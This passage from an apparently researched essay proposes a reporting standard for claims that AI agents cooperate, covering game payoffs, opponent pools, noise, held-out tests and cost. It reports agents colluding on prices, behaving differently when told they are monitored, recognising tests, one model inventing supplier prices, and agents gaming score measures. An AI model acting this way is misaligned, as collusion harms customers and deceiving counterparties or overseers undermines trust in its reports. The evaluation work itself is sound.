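More matches would make the 86% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 50%. Held-out opponents wouldn't help much if agents can recognise the test from its format. A prisoner's dilemma with numbered rounds and a payoff table is especially easy to recognise, since deployed agents rarely do anything like it.

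A pricing experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. On a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (monopoly), agents told to maximise profit averaged 0.44. The average fell to 0.28 when the prompt added that their behaviour would be monitored, but stayed at 0.44 when the prompt said that only their thoughts would be monitored. Results varied widely within each condition, so the drop is only suggestive.

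The experiment also tested a response to announced monitoring, and an agent that infers it is being tested might react differently. To study that, evaluators could keep the payoffs, partners and rules the same and vary only the clues that it is a test, such as whether the match looks like a game or like ordinary business correspondence. They could also ask separate copies of the agent how likely each version is to be a test, so that the question doesn't influence play.

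### Should evaluators measure the underlying properties instead?

Some researchers in cooperative AI argue that further prisoner's dilemma experiments are unlikely to help. In their view, researchers can learn little about complex situations from simple games, while complex simulations make it hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Small changes in wording can alter the results. The classic games have probably appeared in models' training data, and models may recognise that they are being tested. A model may also cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its own goals, which would give false reassurance about more capable successors.

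These researchers propose to measure the properties that produce cooperation or conflict. These include capabilities (what an agent can do, such as predicting how others will respond) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as keeping a promise even when that leaves it worse off). Deception involves both, since an agent may be able to deceive but rarely do it. The researchers would study how each property affects the outcome for a group and measure how strongly a given agent has it. Evaluators can test one property with many different tasks, some hard to recognise as tests.

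Incompetence is now less of a worry for strong models, but it still is for some cheap ones. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old supplier's prices. This was dishonest, but it was purposeful bargaining. GPT-5 Nano's plans in Lee's market contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near its rivals' prices. Calling its behaviour cooperation or defection would imply a strategy that it probably didn't have.

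Simple games have known payoffs, so evaluators have exact benchmarks. Lee could tell that a price of 3.00 was bad for everyone because the market's monopoly price was calculable. In an open-ended business simulation, nobody knows the best possible result. Simple games also let evaluators change one partner and keep everything else the same. Smith and colleagues make a similar case for varying whether the tested agents are the majority or the minority in Concordia, because controlled changes make it easier to attribute a result to the tested agent. However, their scenarios rewarded cooperation, so the contest couldn't test whether an agent knows when to refuse.

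Measuring agents separately can't replace testing them as a group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents, and warns that harmless individual quirks could add up to bad outcomes for the group. In Lee's study, results from single-model markets were a poor guide to the mixed market. The four single-model markets averaged 0.40 on the profit scale, but the mixed market, with one seller per model, scored 0.02.

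A controlled game can show that changing an agent's partner changed its behaviour under a particular prompt and set of payoffs. Evaluators can use a series of property tests to check whether a tendency persists across many situations, which is closer to what people mean when they call an agent trustworthy. The two methods work best together. For example, an evaluator could measure how often a model refuses invitations to fix prices, use the result to predict prices in a mixed market, and then run the market to check the prediction. If the prediction was wrong, either the measured property was incomplete or the group had changed the agents' behaviour.

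### Measures that belong beside a cooperation rate

Welfare, exploitability and conduct after provocation can all be calculated for the ten-round example. Exploitability here is the most that any opponent could earn against the agent, when steady cooperation would give that opponent 30 points:

| Strategy | Cooperation rate in the 80/20 pool | Combined points with tit for tat | Combined points with always defect | Most an opponent could earn | Response to a single defection |
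|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 60 | 50 | 50 | Keeps cooperating |
| Tit for tat | 82% | 60 | 23 | 32 | Defects once |
| Grim trigger | 82% | 60 | 23 | 32 | Defects until the end |
| Always defect | 0% | 23 | 20 | 10 | Keeps defecting |

Always cooperate has the best welfare figures, even against always defect, which takes all 50 points when the two meet. Always defect is the hardest to exploit, but it does so by making cooperation impossible. Tit for tat and grim trigger differ only in the last column. An evaluator who reported just one of these measures could therefore reward a strategy that few people would want to deal with.

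Training opponents to exploit a language model can give only a lower limit on how exploitable it is. Differences in earnings between partners can also reveal a weakness. When two Gemini sellers shared Lee's market with two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less on average and earned 0.28 more on the profit scale. Across all of Lee's markets, after the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers cut their own prices in response to only 22% of new undercuts.

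Whether such a response is desirable depends on how it affects people outside the game. A price cut protects the seller and immediately helps customers, but fear of price wars also helped keep prices high in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. Evaluators therefore need to measure the effects on outsiders directly, for example by measuring customer surplus and counting false statements to suppliers and refused refunds. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it invented the number, which excludes honest mistakes.

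Sellers' profits are a poor substitute for such measures. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the average profit score from 0.44 to 0.19 but raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90, close to the monopoly price of 1.93. If both sellers had charged a steady 1.90, they would have earned almost the full monopoly profit, so their prices must have differed or fluctuated. Customers may have bought mostly from the cheaper seller. Without knowing customers' surplus, we can't tell whether the instruction helped them.

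Other experiments with such instructions also had conflicting results. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an anti-collusion prompt lowered prices almost to cost. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion among GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but outside enforcement did.

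## A standard for reporting that an agent cooperates

No existing guideline specifies how much of a cooperation test evaluators should describe when they publish the result. The standard below is a new proposal that no organisation has adopted. It combines published advice on evaluations with checks for the effects of opponents, noise, match length and selection.

### Recommendations it builds on

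In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers on multi-agent learning, in which several agents train to reach a shared goal. A third of them gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Gorsane and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known comparison in which one learning method, QMIX, beat another, VDN, on 14 maps of the video game StarCraft. On six of these maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the two methods performed equally well. An evaluator who picks opponents after seeing the results could change a cooperation ranking in the same way. Gorsane and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers fix the set of tests, and that researchers carry out ten independent training runs, report 95% confidence intervals and publish their raw data.

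*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers would report the exact model version, prompting methods, number of runs, uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions. They would also state what evidence would overturn their conclusions and whether they registered those criteria in advance.

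General guidelines for testing language models also exist. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start. But the NAAIMES document leaves out tests of agents and tests of propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), and a cooperation test is usually both.

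Advice on capability tests doesn't always apply to tests of propensity. To find out what a model can do, evaluators may reasonably adjust the prompt until the model performs at its best. If they adjusted the prompt until an agent cooperated, they would learn little about how often it cooperates in normal use.

Huynh and colleagues give the closest advice on cooperation itself. They recommend varying the incentives and the partners' behaviour, testing mixed groups, and comparing each player's payoff with the group's welfare. They also recommend counting the contributions that players make after the outcome is settled.

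### A template for the claim

A claim that an agent cooperates should fit this form:

> [Agent and exact version], given [instructions and settings], played [game and payoffs] against [opponents and how the evaluator chose them] in [proportions of each opponent]. With [noise] and [horizon], it scored [result and uncertainty] on [measure]. The claim fails when [condition].

The instructions include everything the agent read about its partners. The settings include how much of the history it saw and the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), a study of language models in card and board games, recommends checking a result at a second temperature before treating it as a property of the model.

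Evaluators need to state the mix of opponents even if every opponent has an equal share. The horizon includes both the number of rounds and what the players knew about the end of the match. If evaluators claim that the agent behaves responsibly, their measure must also cover effects on people outside the game.

The final field adapts McCaslin and colleagues' request for conditions that would overturn a conclusion. It keeps readers from applying a result to a pool where the evaluator already knows it doesn't hold.

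### What to publish with the claim

Seven items should accompany the claim:

- **The full payoff and cooperation tables.** Readers can then calculate the result for the mix of partners they expect. They need both tables because two agents with the same cooperation rate can earn very different payoffs. For games with more than two players, each entry describes a group instead of a pair.
- **Separate results for self-play and cross-play.** Developers can practise self-play without access to anyone else's agents. One Melting Pot test gives every place in the game to the same agent, and Leibo and colleagues point out that it would no longer test generalisation if developers included it in training.
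- **A sweep of the defectors' share from 0 to 100%, with the share at which the claim fails.** In a two-player game, this takes only arithmetic on the tables. In group games, evaluators have to run each composition, because one changed partner can affect everyone's result.
- **At least three noise levels and three match lengths, in every combination.** If each player's moves go wrong with probability ε, a match of n rounds contains 2εn mistaken moves on average. Noise of 0, 1% and 5% with lengths of 10, 50 and 200 rounds covers everything from no mistakes to about 20 per match.
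- **Results against held-out opponents, apart from the rest.** Evaluators can follow *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which keeps the original Melting Pot's separation of training partners from test opponents. A large gap between the two sets of results may mean that the developer fitted the agent to the public pool.
- **The largest change from removing any one opponent, and from duplicating any one.** Tit for tat would have lost Axelrod's first tournament if Downing's program hadn't entered, so a single opponent can decide a ranking. This check needs no new matches in a two-player game.
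- **Errors calculated over matches, seeds and opponents.** A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run. In *Instrumenting Failure*, the seeds at temperature zero changed only the cards or starting positions, so the error ranges left out uncertainty about the model.

Huynh and colleagues warn that identical results don't prove that an agent always behaves the same way. Even if an agent cooperates throughout all 20 matches against one opponent, the chance that it would do something else in the next match could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

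Evaluators should also fix the pool, the measure and the analysis before testing. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a test of low-cost models on a new strategy game, is a good example. The researchers used seeds 1 to 1,000 for development and reserved another 100 for the test. They played each test game once, had each side of a pairing play from both starting positions, and committed to publishing both sets of results if they had to rerun a batch. They also dated every change to the plan, so readers can see which experiments they added after looking at earlier results.

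### Three strengths of claim

The weakest useful claim covers a stated pool of opponents. For example, an evaluator might report that an agent cooperated in 80% of its moves against 12 named opponents, each faced equally often. The evaluator needs to repeat the matches enough times to average out luck, and even then the result doesn't show how often the agent would cooperate against a different mix.

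A stronger claim covers a stated range of pools, such as every mix in which at most 30% of opponents always defect. An agent's cooperation rate in a two-player game is a weighted average, so its lowest value always occurs at an extreme mix. In this example, the evaluator can find it by giving 30% of the pool to always defect and the other 70% to whichever remaining opponent the agent cooperates with least. (If the agent cooperates even less with that opponent than with always defect, the lowest rate comes from a pool of that opponent alone.)

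Extending the range to untested opponents requires a wider margin of error. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a question-and-answer benchmark (benchmark accuracy) and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

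The same happens with opponents. Suppose an agent plays 20 matches against each of 12 opponents. For that exact pool, the standard error of its cooperation rate is at most about 3 percentage points. If the 12 are a random sample from a wider population, and the agent's true cooperation rate varies across that population with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for the wider population is about 9 points. Even 9 points is too low if one designer with a particular idea of how partners behave created all 12 opponents.

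The strongest claim is that the agent withstands opponents that seek to exploit it. To support this claim, evaluators should report the most that any exploiter earned and the least that the agent earned. The agent's cooperation rate with exploiters is the wrong measure, because an agent that kept cooperating while being exploited would get a perfect score. Evaluators should also report its cooperation rate with ordinary partners, since an agent can avoid exploitation by never cooperating.

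A claim that an agent cooperates depends on how hard the exploiters in the opponent pool tried to take advantage of it. The report should state whether the exploiters' designers could see the agent's instructions and how many attempts they made. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) provides a precedent by testing rules for a simulated marketplace against language model attackers with optimised prompts.

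### Rewriting "tit for tat is cooperative"

The sentence "tit for tat is cooperative" leaves out every condition in the template. The reruns of Axelrod's second tournament by Knight and colleagues supply most of them:

> Tit for tat (program k92r) played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against an equal mix of the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament, including a copy of itself. Without noise, in matches of 63 to 308 rounds whose length the programs did not know, it cooperated in 92% of its moves, averaged over 25,000 runs. With 1% noise, it cooperated in 70% of its moves. Without noise, the rate falls below 50% if programs that always defect are added and make up more than 46% of the pool.

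The 46% comes from a short calculation. Tit for tat cooperates only in the first round against always defect, which is about 0.7% of its moves at these lengths. If the added defectors make up a share d of the enlarged pool, the cooperation rate is

0.922(1 − d) + 0.007d

This equals one half when d is about 0.46. A claim that tit for tat cooperates in at least 75% of its moves would fail once d exceeds about 0.19.

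Removing or duplicating one opponent hardly changes tit for tat's average cooperation rate. Because its rate against any single program lies between 0 and 100%, removing one of the 63 could raise the average by at most 1.5 percentage points or lower it by at most 0.1, and duplicating one could lower it by at most 1.4 points or raise it by at most 0.1. When Knight and colleagues added all of Stewart and Plotkin's strategies, the rate fell only to 89%. The cooperation rate is therefore much more robust than tit for tat's ranking, since tit for tat lost first place in more than a third of the reruns.

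This report would still need a third noise level and some short matches, such as ten rounds. But the strongest kind of claim is easy to make for tit for tat because its whole rule is known. Without noise, no opponent can earn more than 3n + 2 points against it in n rounds, which is 2 more than steady cooperation earns, and no opponent can finish more than 5 points ahead of it. These limits follow from the rule, so nobody has to train an exploiter to check them.

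### Rewriting a claim about language models

Zúñiga Bolívar writes that "cooperative bias persists across providers". The evidence is the count mentioned earlier, in which cooperation won most often in 10 of 12 combinations from a balanced start without noise. The study itself limits this conclusion to the strategies it tested and publishes results for the other starting conditions, so most of a fuller claim is available. For one of the models, it could read:

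Claude Sonnet 4.6, under the default prompt, wrote 75 programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, 25 each of aggressive, cooperative and neutral. In 1,000-round matches without noise, the neutral programs cooperated in 76% of their moves against an equal mix of the three kinds. Their rate was at least 64% in every mix with no more than half aggressive opponents. It fell below 50% when aggressive opponents exceeded 70% of the pool and the other two kinds split the rest equally. In populations of 12, aggression took over in 2% of 500 runs from a balanced start without noise, compared with 33% expected by chance, and in 60% from an aggressive majority with 10% noise, compared with 67% by chance.

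The longer version makes two limits of the evidence easier to see. Claude wrote all the opponents as well as the programs under test, so the result is closer to self-play than to cross-play. The claim is also about programs the model wrote in advance, and the model might choose differently if it played each round itself.

The 500 runs all drew on the same 75 programs, so they show how much luck affects selection among those programs, but not how much the result would change if Claude wrote another 75. To measure that, an evaluator could have the model write several sets and treat each set as one observation.

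The same calculations for all four models, using the default prompt, produce an unexpected pattern:

| Model | Cooperation rate of neutral programs, equal mix | Aggressive share at which the rate falls below 50% | Aggressive takeovers, balanced start, no noise | Aggressive takeovers, aggressive majority, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 70% | 2% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 55% | 2% | 61% |
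| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | Never | 14% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 62% | 46% | 2% | 52% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's neutral programs cooperated the most, but aggressive programs also took over its populations most often. GPT-5.4 Mini's neutral programs cooperated the least, yet its populations best resisted an aggressive majority. The payoffs explain much of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive programs still cooperated in 41% of their moves against one another and earned between 2.0 and 2.4 points a round. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs almost never cooperated and earned little more than 1 point, so selection worked strongly against them.

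"Cooperative bias" could refer to either measure, and a reader who wanted the most cooperative model would choose a different one depending on which measure they had in mind. The template prevents this confusion by requiring the evaluator to name the measure.

### What the tests cost

Suppose an evaluator tests one agent against 12 opponents, including its own copy, at three noise levels and three match lengths, with 20 repeats of each combination. That comes to 12 × 3 × 3 × 20 = 2,160 matches. With lengths of 10, 50 and 200 rounds, the agent makes 187,200 moves. If each move takes one call to a language model, this is about three times the 61,571 paid calls in *Legal Is Not Good*. If four of the 12 opponents are also language models, their moves raise the total to 249,600 calls.

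The cost depends mostly on the longest matches, because the history the agent reads before each move grows every round. With a prompt of 300 tokens of rules (a token is a short piece of text) plus 10 tokens for each past round, the tested agent would read about 209 million tokens, 89% of them in the 200-round matches. If it also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning per move, it would write about 94 million. At illustrative prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the full set of tests would cost about $680, or $6,800 for a model at ten times those prices.

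Those sums are small for a company that trains frontier models, but they may be too much for an academic group that wants to compare 20 agents. Cost already affects what researchers test. Tewolde and colleagues chose their six models partly to limit the expense, and each model made 8,586 decisions.

Evaluators can save money by repeating the 200-round matches only five times. This cuts the total from 187,200 moves to 79,200 but makes the results for long matches less precise. The defector sweep and the removal and duplication checks cost nothing extra in two-player games.

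A cheaper minimum would use six opponents:

- always cooperate
- always defect
- tit for tat
- a program that defects once, in round 3, and otherwise cooperates
- a copy of the tested agent
- one held-out language model

The evaluator would play matches of 10 and 50 rounds, with ten repeats. Half of the matches would run normally. In the other half, the evaluator would change the agent's move in round 2 to a defection, to check whether the pair returns to cooperation. Forcing a mistake is more efficient than adding random noise, because random mistakes are rare in short matches.

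This minimum takes 6 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 240 matches and 7,200 moves by the tested agent. That is one ninth of the matches and about 4% of the moves in the full version. At the same illustrative prices, it would cost around $22. The results support a claim only about the stated pool. A single held-out opponent can reveal a problem, but can't show that the agent does well with unfamiliar partners in general.

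NAAIMES treats as an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A cheaper cooperation test can, if the evaluator makes a correspondingly narrower claim. An evaluator who can afford more matches should usually add opponents before adding repeats. In the earlier example, 24 opponents with ten repeats each would take as many matches as 12 opponents with 20, but would reduce the standard error for the wider population from about 9 points to about 7.

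### Objections to the standard

No opponent pool is representative. A shopping agent and an agent that negotiates contracts will meet different partners, and both sets will change as companies release new models. A careful report about one pool is still useful if it includes the full tables, because readers can replace the evaluator's mix of opponents with a better one, though some researchers will object that such a report gives a false sense of precision. An operator could, for example, record how real partners behave and match them to the most similar opponents in the test.

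This works less well when some partners resemble nothing in the pool. Suppose 70% of an agent's partners match tested opponents, and the agent cooperates in 80% of its moves with them. If we know nothing about how it treats the other 30%, and all matches are equally long, its overall cooperation rate could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 80%, and when the range is wide, the evaluator can see which opponents to add next.

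Developers may also tune their agents to a public pool or exploit the measure itself. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* describes work by Gallego in which agents raised their scores on social measures without improving welfare, for instance by manipulating the state of the game.

Held-out opponents are the obvious defence, and an independent body could manage them. NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outside researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST runs the tests. A similar programme for cooperation could collect opponents from several groups, publish the results under code names, and release the opponents after retiring them. Readers would get the full tables, but developers couldn't train against the opponents still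 in use.

Secrecy alone isn't enough if developers can submit as many versions as they like. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions, and each score has an independent standard error of 3 percentage points. On average, the highest score will be 4.6 points above the versions' true level. The body running the test should therefore limit submissions and publish all results, or test the chosen version again against new opponents.

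The last objection is that worst-case results are a poor guide to normal use. An exploiter that trained for weeks against one agent may never appear in practice, and a determined attacker can find some weakness in almost any agent. Evaluators therefore shouldn't average results against exploiters into the main score or treat every successful attack as equally serious.

Worst-case scores still distinguish agents that look alike with ordinary partners. For example, always cooperate and tit for tat play identically with cooperative partners. But over ten rounds against an opponent that maximizes its own score, always cooperate would earn nothing and tit for tat would earn 27 points. People also build exploiters when they can gain from it, as the Southampton team did to win a tournament.

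The effort it took to find a damaging opponent helps readers judge how much that opponent matters. If an evaluator found it within ten attempts, other people will probably find it too. If the search took 10,000 attempts and access to the agent's private instructions, most operators can give the result less weight, although an operator whose agent handles large payments may still want to fix the weakness before using the agent.
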